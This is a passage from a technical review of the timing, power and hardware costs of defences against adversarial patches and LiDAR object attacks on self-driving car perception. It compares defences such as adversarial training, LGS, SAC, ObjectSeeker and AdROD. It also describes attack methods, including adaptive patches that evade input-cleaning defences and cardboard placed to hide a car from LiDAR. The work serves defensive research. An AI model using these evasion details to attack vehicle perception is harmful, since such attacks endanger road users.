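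Even the dense peak is far above what a detector achieves. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a small YOLO detector at 66.9 images per second on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older development board. A small YOLOv5 network needs roughly 16.5 billion operations for an image of the size they used, so the board performed about 1.1 trillion useful operations per second, compared with an advertised peak of 32 trillion. Part of this gap arises because the peak assumes 8-bit numbers and counts all the board's processors, while research code often uses numbers with more bits and runs on one processor. The detector also spends time moving data and running NMS.

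Memory bandwidth sets a second limit. If a network needs N operations and has to move M bytes, and the chip can perform P operations and move B bytes per second, the running time t is at least:

t ≥ max(N/P, M/B)

Reading the weights of a large driving model once, assuming 10 billion 8-bit weights, takes 49 milliseconds on Orin and 37 on Thor. Thor has four times the peak computing power but only a third more bandwidth, so it cuts the reading time by only a quarter. SemiAnalysis infers from Tesla's large increase in bandwidth that the previous computer, Hardware 3, was hard to use fully. Electrek also suspects a bandwidth bottleneck, although it estimates Hardware 4's bandwidth at 384 GB/s for the whole computer, which doesn't match 224 GB/s per chip. A defence that rereads the camera picture and loads its own network uses the same memory as the detector, so it can slow the detector even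 when the chip has idle arithmetic units.

Claims about future chips need the same care. Tom's Hardware reports that Elon Musk has said Tesla's next chip, AI5, will be 40 times better than AI4 by some metrics. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip*, cites a much smaller figure from Musk, about five times the useful computing power of the two-chip AI4 computer.

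### Heat, electricity and a ten-year life

A computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, which the car has to remove. NVIDIA specifies its DRIVE AGX Thor developer kit for air temperatures up to 35 or 45 °C, depending on the version. The inside of a car parked in the sun gets hotter than that, so a production computer needs stronger cooling and parts that tolerate more heat. An overheating chip usually slows its clock, which makes every calculation take longer, so engineers should time a defence on a hot computer as well as a cool one.

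To estimate the effect on driving range, assume that an electric car uses 150 watt-hours per kilometre and averages 50 km/h. A 160-watt computer then adds 3.2 watt-hours per kilometre, or 2%, and a 350-watt computer adds 5%. Alvarez reports an estimate of up to 800 watts for the AI5 system, which would add 11% if the computer always ran at full load. At 25 km/h in city traffic, these percentages double. A defence that used an extra 50 watts would reduce range by less than 1% at 50 km/h, so cooling will often be the stricter limit.

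Automotive-grade parts also have to pass tests for heat, cold, vibration and long service. A chip added just for a defence has to pass the same tests as the rest of the computer. Not every robotaxi uses automotive-grade parts throughout. In ChinaEVHome's *Pony.ai Debuts Seventh-Gen Robotaxi with 1016 TOPS, Cuts Cost 70%* (2025), Zhang Ning of Pony.ai, a Waymo competitor, says that some of Waymo's components are still industrial-grade.

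The manufacturer chooses the hardware before production starts, and the car then has to run on it for years. Gasgoo gives the design life of Pony.ai's computer as 10 years or 600,000 kilometres. Pony.ai introduced Orin-based computers in 2022 and 2025 and has announced a successor, according to AAP's *Pony.ai Announces New Generation Autonomous Driving Compute Platform*. Attackers can use newer hardware and methods throughout the life of the older cars.

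A software update can add a defence later only if the defence fits the old chip. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Nio rolls out NWM assisted-driving update to more than 700,000 cars* describes a release for cars with either Orin or NX9031 chips, including cars bought four years earlier. A defence in such a release has to run on the weaker computer, or NIO has to maintain two versions. A manufacturer can also replace the computer. Tesla's *AI Computer Installations* describes a free upgrade for owners who bought its Full Self-Driving package and have one of two older computers. Replacing the computers in a whole fleet would be expensive, so a manufacturer that expects new attacks has good reason to leave some computing capacity unused at the start.

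### Can the backup computer run a defence?

In a partially automated car, the driver can take over when the computer fails. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains that a more highly automated car has to keep working after a failure until it reaches a safe state, so it needs backup steering, brakes, sensors and control software. A second computer installed as a backup may seem to have spare capacity for a defence.

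The second chip in Tesla's AI4 computer isn't spare, because the two chips run the same tasks and check each other's results, according to the fan site TeslaMagz. The check catches hardware faults but doesn't stop an adversarial patch, because two copies of the same network make the same mistake on the same picture. Tesla could run a different detector on the second chip and treat disagreement as a warning. It would then need another way to find hardware faults, since two different detectors can disagree even when both chips are working.

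Other designs start backup programs only when needed. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) studies cars that respond to a computer failure by shutting down non-critical applications and using the freed capacity for critical ones. In a scenario with a balanced mix of both kinds, this reduced redundancy overhead by 80% compared with keeping every backup running.

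A defence could be one of the applications that the car shuts down when a computer fails. Suppose the driving software needs 70% of one computer and the defence needs 50%. Two computers can run both, but if one fails, the other has only 30% left after running the driving software, so the defence must stop. The car would then pull over undefended, which may be tolerable for a minute. But if the manufacturer's safety argument depends on the defence, the defence is critical too. Each computer would then have to be able to run both programs alone, which is impossible because together they need 120% of its capacity.

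### Making room on the chip

Engineers can also free capacity by reducing the memory and computation the detector needs. They usually train networks with 32-bit numbers. Quantisation replaces each number w with a small integer, q = round(w/s), where s is a fixed step size. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.237 becomes 24, which represents 0.24. An 8-bit integer takes a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit number, and the chip can multiply more 8-bit integers at once.

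*Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025) found that 8-bit YOLO detectors ran about 1.5 to 3.3 times faster but lost about 3 to 7% of their accuracy. A detector that took 14 milliseconds at full precision would take 4 to 9 after quantisation, which frees 5 to 10 milliseconds per frame for a defence. However, the detector would be somewhat less accurate even when nobody is attacking.

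Pruning removes weights that contribute little. On a chip that supports sparse networks, it can at most double the speed, and only if the zeros follow the pattern the hardware requires.

A defence can move some of its work off the graphics processor, which normally runs the detector. Orin has a separate deep-learning accelerator, and Thor has circuits for image processing and for optical flow, the movement of each part of the picture between frames. A defence that smooths the picture or checks whether an object moves plausibly could use this hardware while the detector runs, although it all shares the same memory.

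A scheduler can give the defence lower priority than the detector, so that the defence uses only leftover time, but the defence then gets the least time in heavy traffic. The alternative is to reserve part of the chip for the defence, which NVIDIA supports on Jetson Thor's graphics processor. That part stays reserved even when the defence is idle, so this approach suits a defence that runs on every frame better than one that rarely runs.

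### Does compression weaken a defence?

The evidence on how compression affects robustness is mixed and mostly comes from other kinds of network. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites work by Costa and colleagues, who found 8-bit networks on small devices more robust to some attacks than full-precision ones. They reused existing attacks and did not consider hardware-specific weaknesses, so an attacker who targets the compressed network might do better.

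*AERIAL* (2026) tested whether quantisation merely makes attacks harder to compute, using networks that classify brain signals. Attacks computed directly on the 8-bit network reduced its accuracy to 22.57%, and attacks computed on the full-precision version reduced it to 22.78%. An attack is therefore almost as effective when the attacker has only the original network, and quantisation gave no real protection in this test. The result may not carry over to cameras. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) proposes defending against patches by training the network on patches made for quantised models, while varying the number of bits during training.

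Compression can also break the defence. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five methods for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a network during training. The methods found the backdoor in 2 of 10 experiments at full precision and in none after 8-bit quantisation, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. A drop from two to zero is weak evidence, and a backdoor is a different threat from a patch. But on one image dataset the network's ordinary accuracy was 90.8% before and after quantisation, so an accuracy test would not have revealed any change in the defence. A manufacturer therefore has to repeat the attack tests on the compressed network it installs in the car.

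The defence by Wu and colleagues generates new detector weights for every frame, whereas engineers normally quantise and optimise a network once, before installation. The new weights would probably need quantising each time, which would reduce the gain.

### A worked budget

The measurements by Wu and colleagues imply that λ, the undefended detector's time for one image, was about 14 milliseconds on their board. If the common 100-millisecond deadline applies to perception alone, and other perception work, such as image preparation, tracking and fusion, takes 40% of it, then 60 milliseconds, or 4.3λ, remain for the detector and its defence. The detector uses 1λ, which leaves 3.3λ, about 46 milliseconds, for the defence. Wu and colleagues timed defences with total overheads from 1.1λ to 96.6λ, so only some of them fit this budget.

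With D as the deadline, W as the other work and n as the number of cameras processed one after another, the available overhead per camera is:

(D − W) / (n · λ)

The table applies this to a chip with twice the throughput and to a car with eight cameras. It assumes that W does not grow with the number of cameras, which is generous.

| Case | Detector time, all cameras | Other work (assumed) | Available per camera |
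|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | 14 ms | 40 ms | 4.3λ |
| One camera, all work twice as fast | 7 ms | 20 ms | 11.4λ |
| One camera, only the detector twice as fast | 7 ms | 40 ms | 8.6λ |
| Eight cameras | 112 ms | 40 ms | 0.5λ |
| Eight cameras, all work twice as fast | 56 ms | 20 ms | 1.4λ |
| Eight cameras, only the detector twice as fast | 56 ms | 40 ms | 1.1λ |

In the last five rows, as in the first, a value below 1λ means that even the undefended detector misses the deadline. Eight cameras are therefore too many for the original chip. A graphics processor can often process eight pictures together in less than eight times as long as it takes to process one, so the real figure would be somewhat better. With eight cameras and a chip that does everything twice as fast, 24 milliseconds remain for the defence. The manufacturer could use 3 milliseconds on each camera, or defend only the forward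 camera and give it a total of 4.4λ.

The camera's frame rate can set a stricter limit than the deadline. At 30 frames per second, the graphics processor has 33 milliseconds per frame, which lowers the limit for one camera on the original chip from 4.3λ to 2.4λ. The manufacturer can relax this limit by processing fewer frames. In simulated approaches to a stop sign with a patch, Wu and colleagues reduced the perception rate from 20 to as few as 5 frames per second. At 20 to 30 km/h, the defended car still almost never missed the sign. At 40 km/h, the version that runs on every frame missed none, but the version that waits for an alarm missed more signs at 5 to 10 frames per second. Because the sign was stationary, these tests are weak evidence of how the defence would handle a pedestrian stepping into the road.

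### What development boards reveal about cost

Most published running times for defences were measured on Jetson boards or on laptop and desktop graphics cards, and the choice of device can change the result severalfold. *PatchBlock* (2026), a defence against patches, took 0.326 seconds on a laptop and 1.384 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board much less powerful than the automotive Orin. The paper describes this as feasible for real-time use, but a car at 40 km/h travels 15 metres in 1.384 seconds. The accelerated driving model by Li and colleagues was about six times slower on a Jetson Thor than on a workstation card.

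Wu and colleagues express overhead in λ to make it independent of the device. This works well if the defence consists mainly of repeated detector runs, because the defence and the detector then speed up together, but less well for steps on the general-purpose processor. If such a step takes 14 milliseconds, or 1λ, on one chip, it takes 2λ on a chip that halves the detector's time but leaves the step's time unchanged.

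A Jetson board is still a better stand-in for a car's computer than a desktop graphics card. The robot and automotive versions of Thor have the same memory bandwidth and nearly the same peak computing power. But a defence that appears to add no delay on an idle board may require a carmaker to buy a larger chip once it shares the computer with the rest of the driving software. The price of a developer kit doesn't indicate what that chip costs in a production car.

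## Which defences run on every frame, and what do they cost?

Wu and colleagues measured the overhead of six defences. Only two of them, adversarial training and a filter that smooths out sharp contrasts, fit the budget of 4.3λ for one forward camera's detector and defence.

The table shows how often attacks still succeeded, with one attack for each kind of object, and how accurate the detector remained on ordinary pictures. Accuracy is mean average precision (mAP), which rises as the detector finds more of the real objects and falls as it draws more false boxes.

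| Defence | Overhead | Time at λ = 14 ms | Attack success, stop signs | Attack success, people | Attack success, cars | Benign accuracy (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1λ | 14 ms | 72.8% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 56.2% |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 1λ | 14 ms | 19.0% | 67.6% | 61.4% | 53.9% |
| Gradient smoothing (LGS) | 1.1λ | 15 ms | 52.1% | 56.3% | 64.8% | 47.2% |
| Patch segmentation (SAC) | 5.6λ | 78 ms | 72.8% | 63.5% | 64.4% | 55.8% |
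| JPEG compression | 6.7λ | 94 ms | 75.1% | 67.4% | 89.5% | 53.7% |
| Random ensemble (AdROD-I) | 13.11λ | 184 ms | 19.5% | 17.2% | 24.7% | 54.1% |
| Certified masking (ObjectSeeker) | 96.6λ | 1,352 ms | 65.1% | 52.4% | 91.3% | 55.7% |

Wu and colleagues developed AdROD-I and chose the attacks, so the comparison isn't neutral. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), who developed none of the defences in the table, provide a partial check in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They tested 11 patch defences against 13 kinds of attack. Their images show pedestrians but not driving scenes, and their benchmark predates AdROD-I.

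### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training changes the detector before it goes into the car, so it adds no running time. For each batch of training images, engineers optimise a patch that makes the current network fail, paste it onto the objects, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the error. The adjusted network has different weaknesses, so the next batch needs new patches. The training looks for the weights θ that achieve:

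min over θ of E[ max over p in P of L(θ, x, p, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y the correct boxes, p a patch, P the set of patches the engineers consider, L the detector's error, and E the average over all images. The inner maximum is the attacker's best patch and the outer minimum is the engineers' response to it. If finding each patch takes ten steps, training needs roughly ten times as much computation, but this happens in a data centre rather than in the car. The network stays the same size, so a carmaker can also send the new weights to older cars.

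The set P determines what the network learns. Training on stop signs with patches reduced the success rate of attacks on stop signs from 72.8% to 19.0%. Patches on cars still succeeded in 61.4% of cases, or 50.4% in a variant with freer placement. A square patch on a person succeeded in 64.6% of cases, slightly more than the 58.7% against the ordinary detector.

No manufacturer would train on stop signs alone, so this test exaggerates the problem. But a larger P requires more computation during training, and once the car is on the road, an attacker can search for a pattern outside P, even on a familiar object. Wu and colleagues covered stop signs with semi-transparent patterns. At opacities up to 30%, the detector trained on solid stop-sign patches did worse than AdROD-I, which had trained only on clean pictures.

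### Cleaning the picture

Other defences leave the detector unchanged and try to remove the pattern from the picture first. A typical patch has many sharp colour changes, so local gradient smoothing (LGS) measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours and flattens the areas with the largest differences. This takes about 1.5 milliseconds. Number plates and bicycle spokes have sharp edges too, which helps explain why LGS caused the largest loss of benign accuracy in the table. An attacker can also design a smooth patch. One such patch on stop signs succeeded in 41.4% of cases with LGS and 37.5% without it.

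JPEG compression discards fine detail that the hostile pattern may depend on. It takes 6.7λ because the general-purpose processor does the encoding. A hardware encoder would be faster, but the main problem is that a large visible patch survives compression.

SAC (Segment and Complete) uses a second neural network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch, then completes the marked area to a regular shape and blanks it out. In tests by Wu and colleagues, SAC left the success rates of all four stop-sign attacks unchanged to three decimal places, so the second network apparently detected none of those patches. SAC did far better against patches similar to its training data, cutting the success rate of a square, noise-like patch on people from 58.7% to 12.4%. It also protected traffic lights better than AdROD-I did.

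More varied training data can make a defence much more effective. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a dataset with many more kinds of patch, then tested it on a kind that the dataset didn't contain. The detector's average precision for people rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. Adyolo, another defence that learns to find patches, improved only from 18.3% to 22.4% in the same test.

Overall, input cleaning does better in their benchmark than in the table above. Attacks reduced average precision for people to 30.7%, averaged over 11 detectors. SAC raised it to 60.9%, LGS to 71.6%, and NutNet, the best defence, to 76.5%. NutNet uses a generative network to find parts of the picture that don't resemble clean images.

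The two studies' speed rankings also differ. SAC was the fastest of nine defences in the benchmark, ahead of LGS, while Wu and colleagues found that a detector with LGS ran about five times as fast as one with SAC. The difference is probably due to the software, because the same filter can take far longer on a general-purpose processor than on a graphics processor.

Some cleaning methods are too slow on any plausible car computer. PAD uses a large segmentation model to help find areas that are unrelated to their surroundings in content and texture. It takes about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 40 km/h travels about 330 metres. *PatchBlock* takes about a third of a second on a laptop. Its developers measured longer times for two rivals, 0.43 seconds per image for ODDR and 1.13 for Jedi, which searches for areas with unusually dense, disordered detail.

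Zheng and colleagues designed adaptive attacks that easily bypassed SAC. Penalising sharp colour changes while optimising the patch was enough to get past LGS. Jedi held up better because an attacker can avoid its search only by making the patch less visually busy, which also makes the patch less effective.

PAD was largely unaffected, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its complex segmentation model, because the complexity makes it hard to calculate how changing the patch would affect the result. This is weak reassurance, since an attacker could train a simpler substitute for that model or try many patches without doing the calculation.

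Patches that look like ordinary pictures got past most defences, but they were also much weaker. With no defence, two such patches left average precision at 71% and 73%, while an older noise-like patch reduced it to 34%.

Cleaning an image can also remove real objects. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches with a phone, PAD did worse than many simpler defences because it tended to mistake people for patches and erase them. A car with this fault could fail to detect a pedestrian even when nobody is attacking.

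### Certified masking

Input cleaning depends on assumptions about what a patch looks like. A certified defence instead has a mathematical guarantee against every attack in a stated class, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents such a defence for detectors, and it needs no information about the patch's shape, size or position.

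ObjectSeeker places k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it blanks out the picture on one side and runs the ordinary detector on the other, then repeats this with the sides swapped. If a patch lies entirely to the left of a line, blanking the left side removes it, so the attacker cannot influence the boxes that the detector finds on the right. The default of k = 30 gives 4 × 30 = 120 masked copies. The detector also runs once on the complete picture, so each frame needs 121 runs.

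An unattacked pedestrian now has a box from the complete picture and perhaps dozens more from the masked copies, many of which show only an arm or a leg. To remove the duplicates, the program discards any masked-copy box that has more than 60% of its area inside a box from the complete picture. It then groups the remaining boxes by overlap and replaces each group with one box that contains them all. If a patch has hidden the pedestrian in the complete picture, no box from that picture covers the masked-copy boxes, so the program does not discard them.

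An attacker who knows this rule could try to make the detector draw a misleading box on the complete picture, so that the program discards a correct one. The guarantee has to cover this case. Let g be the pedestrian's true box and m a correct box from a masked copy without the patch. The misleading box must cover more than 60% of m. Part of that overlap may lie outside the pedestrian, but no more than the part of m that lies outside g. The misleading box therefore covers more than this share of the pedestrian:

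(0.6 · area of m − area of m outside g) / area of g

Suppose g has an area of 100 units and m an area of 50. If m lies entirely inside g, the output is still guaranteed to contain a box covering at least 30% of the pedestrian. The guaranteed share falls to 10% if 20 units of m lie outside g, and to zero if 30 units do. An object counts as certified if, for every possible position of the patch, some masked copy without the patch guarantees a share above zero.

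By default, ObjectSeeker guarantees only a box with the right label over some part of the object, however small, and the box may be far too large. This may be enough for a traffic sign, but to steer around a parked lorry, a planner needs the position of its edges. On VOC, a set of everyday photographs, ObjectSeeker certified 58.9% of objects against patches far from them. A variant that also guarantees a reasonably accurate box certified 48.3%.

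On KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car, Xiang and colleagues assumed one square patch covering 1% of the image, or 64 by 64 pixels in a 640 by 640 image. They certified 82.3% of objects when the patch was far from the object, 48.9% when it was close, and 10.3% when it could lie over the object. The rate falls steeply because masks that remove the patch can also hide part of the object. If the patch is on a pedestrian's chest, every mask that removes it also removes everything on one side of it, so the detector has to recognise the pedestrian from the legs or one arm.

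The 10.3% figure is probably too pessimistic for stickers on objects. A patch covering 1% of the picture can completely hide a small, distant object, so no detector could find it. A real sticker on a distant sign shrinks in the picture along with the sign.

The certification program requires the object's true position, so it works only on labelled test pictures. In traffic, the car still runs the more robust detector, but it can't determine whether the guarantee would cover the pedestrian ahead. A manufacturer can use the share of objects certified in testing as evidence about pedestrians in general, if the test pictures resemble the roads where the car will drive.

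The guarantee also covers only attacks that use a single patch to hide an object. *PAD* (2024), which presents a rival defence, reports that ObjectSeeker did badly against attacks outside these limits, sometimes worse than no defence at all. To handle two patches, Xiang and colleagues combined the masks in pairs. Even a reduced set of 40 masks forms 780 pairs, which would take about 11 seconds at 14 milliseconds each.

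Uncertified defences can outperform certified ones against a particular attack. When Zheng and colleagues attacked the YOLOv3 detector with one patch, average precision was 87.4% with NutNet, which is uncertified, and 69.2% with ObjectSeeker, which is certified. But NutNet's result holds only for the attack they used, while no attack within ObjectSeeker's stated class can hide an object it has certified.

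### What is a guarantee worth if it arrives too late?

ObjectSeeker needs about 1.4 seconds per frame on the board that Wu and colleagues used. A car at 40 km/h would reach a pedestrian 12 metres ahead before the first result was ready. ObjectSeeker's proof does not cover timing, so a safety argument would also need a proof that the result arrives before the deadline.

The result could still be useful for objects that come into view early. If exposure, planning and brakes take another 210 milliseconds, a car at 40 km/h needs 26 metres to stop on a dry road, or up to 41 metres if the object appears just after the computer has started processing a frame. At 20 km/h, the figures are 11 and 18 metres. A slow shuttle could therefore rely on certified detection for stop signs and parked cars. However, distant objects look small in the picture, and small objects are harder to certify than large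 ones, so the guarantee is weakest for the objects that the car has the most time to react to.

Xiang and colleagues suggest running ObjectSeeker on only some of the frames. They also tested a faster version with k = 10, which needs 41 detector runs instead of 121 and has almost the same certified share on VOC for patches far from the object. At an image width of 1,280 pixels, this version took 771 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card and 117 on eight, because the cards can process different masked copies at the same time. Halving the image size reduced the time to 40 milliseconds and the certified share only from 58.8% to 58.4%. Halving it again reduced the share to 41.2%.

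A time of 40 milliseconds would fit many perception budgets, but the hardware would use too much power for a normal car. Defending a single camera takes eight NVIDIA RTX A4000 cards, each rated at 140 watts. Their combined 1,120 watts is more than three times the rating of the DRIVE Thor developer kit.

DetectorGuard, an older certified defence, takes only about twice as long as the detector alone, or 28 milliseconds if the detector takes 14. On KITTI, it certified 24.2% of objects against a patch far from the object, 8.3% against one near it and 0.7% against one on it. It raises an alarm rather than recovering the hidden object, and it raised false alarms on 0.2% of clean pictures. At 30 frames per second, that would be 216 false alarms an hour, and the car would need a safe response to each.

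Researchers have found ways to reduce the number of model runs in defences for image classifiers, which only name what a picture shows. PatchCleanser, a certified defence for classifiers, tests masks in pairs, so 36 masks can require about 1,300 runs. *CertMask* (2025) needs far fewer because it chooses masks that cover each possible patch position several times, then counts how often each answer occurs. A similar method may not help a car much, because ObjectSeeker already uses each mask only once when it defends against one patch. The method would mainly help against several patches.

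*SpaNN* (2025) finds patches faster than ObjectSeeker and lets users trade accuracy for speed, but it doesn't provide the same guarantee. Certified detection on a single car chip would need either far fewer masks or a way to reuse computation between masked copies, most of which share large parts of the picture.

### Random ensembles

AdROD-I, which Wu and colleagues presented in August 2026, generates ten new detectors for every frame. Because an attacker has to finish a patch before printing it, the patch has to fool detectors that didn't exist when the attacker designed it.

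A generator network turns random numbers into changes to the detector's weights. If it produced every weight directly, it would need 635 million parameters for a small YOLO detector, 88 times as many as the detector itself. AdROD-I therefore keeps the original weights Θ of each layer and adds a correction made from two narrow matrices:

Θ′ = Θ + B·A

For a layer with 256 × 256 weights, B is 256 × 4 and A is 4 × 256, so the generator produces 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. This reduces its size to about 10 million parameters. The generator is trained to keep the detectors accurate on clean pictures and is penalised for making their weights too similar.

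The same random numbers determine how each detector's input is scrambled. The program divides the picture into 4 by 4 pixel blocks and rearranges the pixels within each block, in a different order for each colour. Each detector is trained to read its own version, while the scrambling distorts the patch. On an ordinary detector without this training, scrambling reduced accuracy from 56.2% to 13.2% and made the attack more successful.

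Wu and colleagues tested the two forms of randomness separately and together. Varying only the weights lowered the attack's success rate on stop signs from 72.8% to 61.3%, and scrambling alone, with suitable training, lowered it to 49.8%. Combining them lowered it to 19.5%. But accepting every box from all ten detectors produced many false boxes, and benign accuracy fell to 42.4%.

AdROD-I recovers most of this accuracy by using differences between the detectors' scores. A patch rarely affects all ten detectors equally, so their scores for a hidden stop sign vary widely, while their scores for harmless false boxes tend to be similar. AdROD-I keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5 and, among the rest, considers only the ten positions where the scores differ most. It then merges the result with the original detector's boxes, which brings accuracy back to 54.1%.

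For K detectors, the total overhead is:

1.148 · K + 1.63 (in units of λ)

Most of the 1.148 comes from running the detectors, since generating the weights and scrambling the picture account for only 0.21. With ten detectors, the board processed 5.4 frames per second, and each result took 184 milliseconds. Two detectors would need 3.9λ, or 55 milliseconds, which fits the 4.3λ budget but not the 2.4λ available if the computer has to keep up with 30 frames per second. Attacks on the YOLO detector succeed more often with smaller ensembles, but with Faster R-CNN, a different type of detector, just two generated versions cut the success rate from 63.5% to 9.0%. AdROD-II, a second version of the defence, saves time by running the ensemble only when a tracked object suddenly disappears.

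The results with real patches depend strongly on the camera. On a private road, Wu and colleagues drove towards a stop sign with a printed patch. Between 8 and 4 metres, the patch hid the sign from the undefended detector in every frame. With AdROD-I, the patch hid it in 2.5% of frames over the whole approach. In a security challenge run by others, a vehicle with a wider-angle camera recorded two versions of the patch at 20 km/h. AdROD-I reduced their success rates from 75.9% to 31.0% and from 71.9% to 21.9%. Judging by the percentages, each patch was probably tested on only about 30 frames, but chance is unlikely to explain success rates around ten times the one on the private road.

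Wu and colleagues also tested AdROD-I against an attacker who knows everything except the random numbers that the car will draw. This attacker uses the generator to produce practice detectors, then optimises one patch against them and the original detector together. The best such patch succeeded in 25.7% of cases, compared with 19.5% for a patch made without this knowledge. In another attack, they tried to make the practice detectors agree with one another so that AdROD-I would no longer detect the hidden sign, but this weakened the patch.

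These figures are encouraging but probably don't show the worst case. The 25.7% came from an attack with two practice detectors. With ten, success fell to 15.3%, below the rate for an attacker who knew nothing about the defence. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so the lower success rate means the search failed to find the best patch. The patch it did find hid the sign from the undefended detector in only 22.2% of cases. A longer or better search might find a patch that works against most of the generated detectors. The adaptive tests also covered only stop signs.

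### Filtering LiDAR scans

LiDAR needs its own defences because an attacker can hide a car from it with ordinary objects. Cardboard held at the right points around a parked car adds laser reflections that stop the detector from reporting a vehicle. *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recovers the hidden vehicle using the car's own reflections, which are still in the scan.

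The program checks the road ahead in every scan. It removes road-surface points, groups the rest into clusters, and picks the cluster that looks most like a vehicle. If the detector has reported no vehicle there, a generative network estimates the surface of a vehicle that would fit the cluster. The program deletes the points too far from this surface, and the detector then examines the cleaned scan. The network learns what vehicles look like, which is easier than learning every object an attacker might use.

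The network produces two estimates, a coarse one with 128 points and a fine one with 512. When a car is distant and reflects few laser pulses, the fine estimate tends to include false points outside the car. The program therefore uses the coarse estimate for clusters of up to 256 points.

Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks on KITTI scans at distances from 10 to 50 metres. The detector found 11% to 26% of the attacked vehicles without the defence and 88% to 95% with it. Each combination of attack and distance had only 60 scans, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. When they trained the network on two of the attacks and tested it on the other two, the detection rate stayed between 87% and 92%. When they trained it on randomly generated clusters instead of real attacks, the detection rate ranged from 72% to 90% and was lowest at long distances.

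They also mounted a LiDAR sensor on a vehicle and drove it towards a parked sedan that was surrounded by cardboard or had an exercise ball on it. The defence recovered the sedan in 87% to 93% of the attacked scans. It recovered a van in 80% (24 of 30 scans), although the training data included vans.

On a workstation, detection and defence together took about 56 milliseconds per attacked scan with the PIXOR detector and 31 with PointPillars, which is faster. An earlier defence by some of the same researchers needed two to three seconds. On a Jetson AGX Orin, detection and defence took 120 milliseconds with PIXOR and 90 with PointPillars. The paper describes this as real-time, but a LiDAR sensor that makes ten scans per second delivers a new one every 100 milliseconds. The board would therefore fall behind during an attack with PIXOR, and with PointPillars it would have 10 milliseconds per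 scan left for everything else.

The paper gives an average of 442 milliseconds in a test with another vehicle driving past, nearly ten times as long as in its other road tests. It does not discuss the difference. The figure may be a misprint for 44, but if it is correct, ordinary traffic can make the defence far too slow.

The defence can also cause harmless objects to be detected as vehicles. In simulated drives past roadside objects, this happened in 2.1% of scans with a bus shelter, 1.3% with a billboard and none with a traffic drum. At ten scans per second, the bus shelter would produce a false vehicle about every five seconds while in range. The tracker would suppress most of these if they were isolated.

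Zhang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence. When they restricted the cardboard to the space between the two vehicles, where it blocks part of the target from the laser, the detection rate was still 86.7%. An informed attacker might place objects so close to the car's body that their points are mistaken for part of its surface, or connect the car to a wall so that the combined cluster no longer resembles a vehicle. In the second case, the check might never raise an alarm, and then the generative network wouldn't run.

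## Can cheap checks spot an attack so that costly defences run only when needed?

The LiDAR defence by Zhang and colleagues runs its generative network only after a quick check raises an alarm. Cars are rarely under attack, so this approach can save almost all of a defence's running time. But the check has to detect the attack, and during an attack the computer still has to finish running the network before each frame's deadline.

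Every check compares two things that should agree, such as an object's position in successive frames or the results of two networks. An attack that changes both in the same way can go unnoticed.

### Comparing an object with its own past

AdROD-II, the on-demand version of the defence by Wu and colleagues, looks for objects that vanish too suddenly. Real objects usually disappear gradually, as they shrink with distance or something covers them. A Kalman filter predicts each tracked object's position and apparent size in the next frame. If an object vanishes without shrinking first, the program puts it on a watch list and keeps predicting its position. If the detector finds the object again within three frames, the program treats the gap as an ordinary error. Otherwise, it raises an alarm.

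The check takes 0.03λ, about 0.4 milliseconds on the test board, because it works with box coordinates instead of pixels. Wu and colleagues chose the three-frame wait after driving towards a stop sign with a printed patch. With a one-frame wait, the patch hid the sign in 3.3% of frames, but ordinary detector errors kept triggering the compute-intensive defence. The patch hid the sign in 5.8% of frames with a three-frame wait and 7.9% with a five-frame wait.

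The method relies on patches failing at some distances. In the same test, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, so the car was already tracking the sign when the patch began to hide it. Wu and colleagues cite *VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) for the observation that changes in distance and viewing angle make it hard for a patch to work continuously.

*VisionGuard* presents a defence for camera perception and evaluates nine attacks in simulation and in physical scenes. Its published code relies on saved sensor data from LGSVL, a driving simulator that its developer no longer maintains. Other researchers can replay this data to see whether a check raises an alarm, but not how the car would drive afterwards.

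An object's movement can also reveal a wrong label. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues) presents PercepGuard, which predicts an object's class from the sequence of its bounding boxes and raises an alarm if the detector's label differs. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared PercepGuard with its own defence. PercepGuard detected 95.9% of attacks, but it also raised false alarms on 23.3% of correctly labelled objects. Yu and colleagues think patches had distorted some of the boxes used in training, so the network learned to label too many objects as vehicles. Gaps in the sequence caused further errors, because a cyclist whose box disappears for a few frames seems to jump ahead at a vehicle's speed.

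### Comparing two tasks on one image

Some cars run a second network that performs instance segmentation, which marks the exact pixels of each object. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare its results with the detector's. An object counts as a match if both networks give it the same label and their boxes overlap sufficiently. If the detector finds N₁ objects, the segmentation network finds N₂, and m of them match, the consistency score works out as:

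C = 2m / (N₁ + N₂)

The check flags an attack when the score falls below a chosen threshold. The Qualcomm researchers tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 driving pictures in which an attack had changed each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255. The best pairs reached an area under the ROC curve of 99.9%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked picture scores lower than a randomly chosen clean one. With one of these pairs and a fixed threshold, the check also detected 99.9% of attacked pictures.

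The paper gives no false-alarm rate and leaves the threshold to the manufacturer. Even a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean frames would cause 1,080 false alarms an hour at 30 frames per second. The two networks together process 20 frames per second, or one every 50 milliseconds. If the car already runs both, comparing them adds very little computation.

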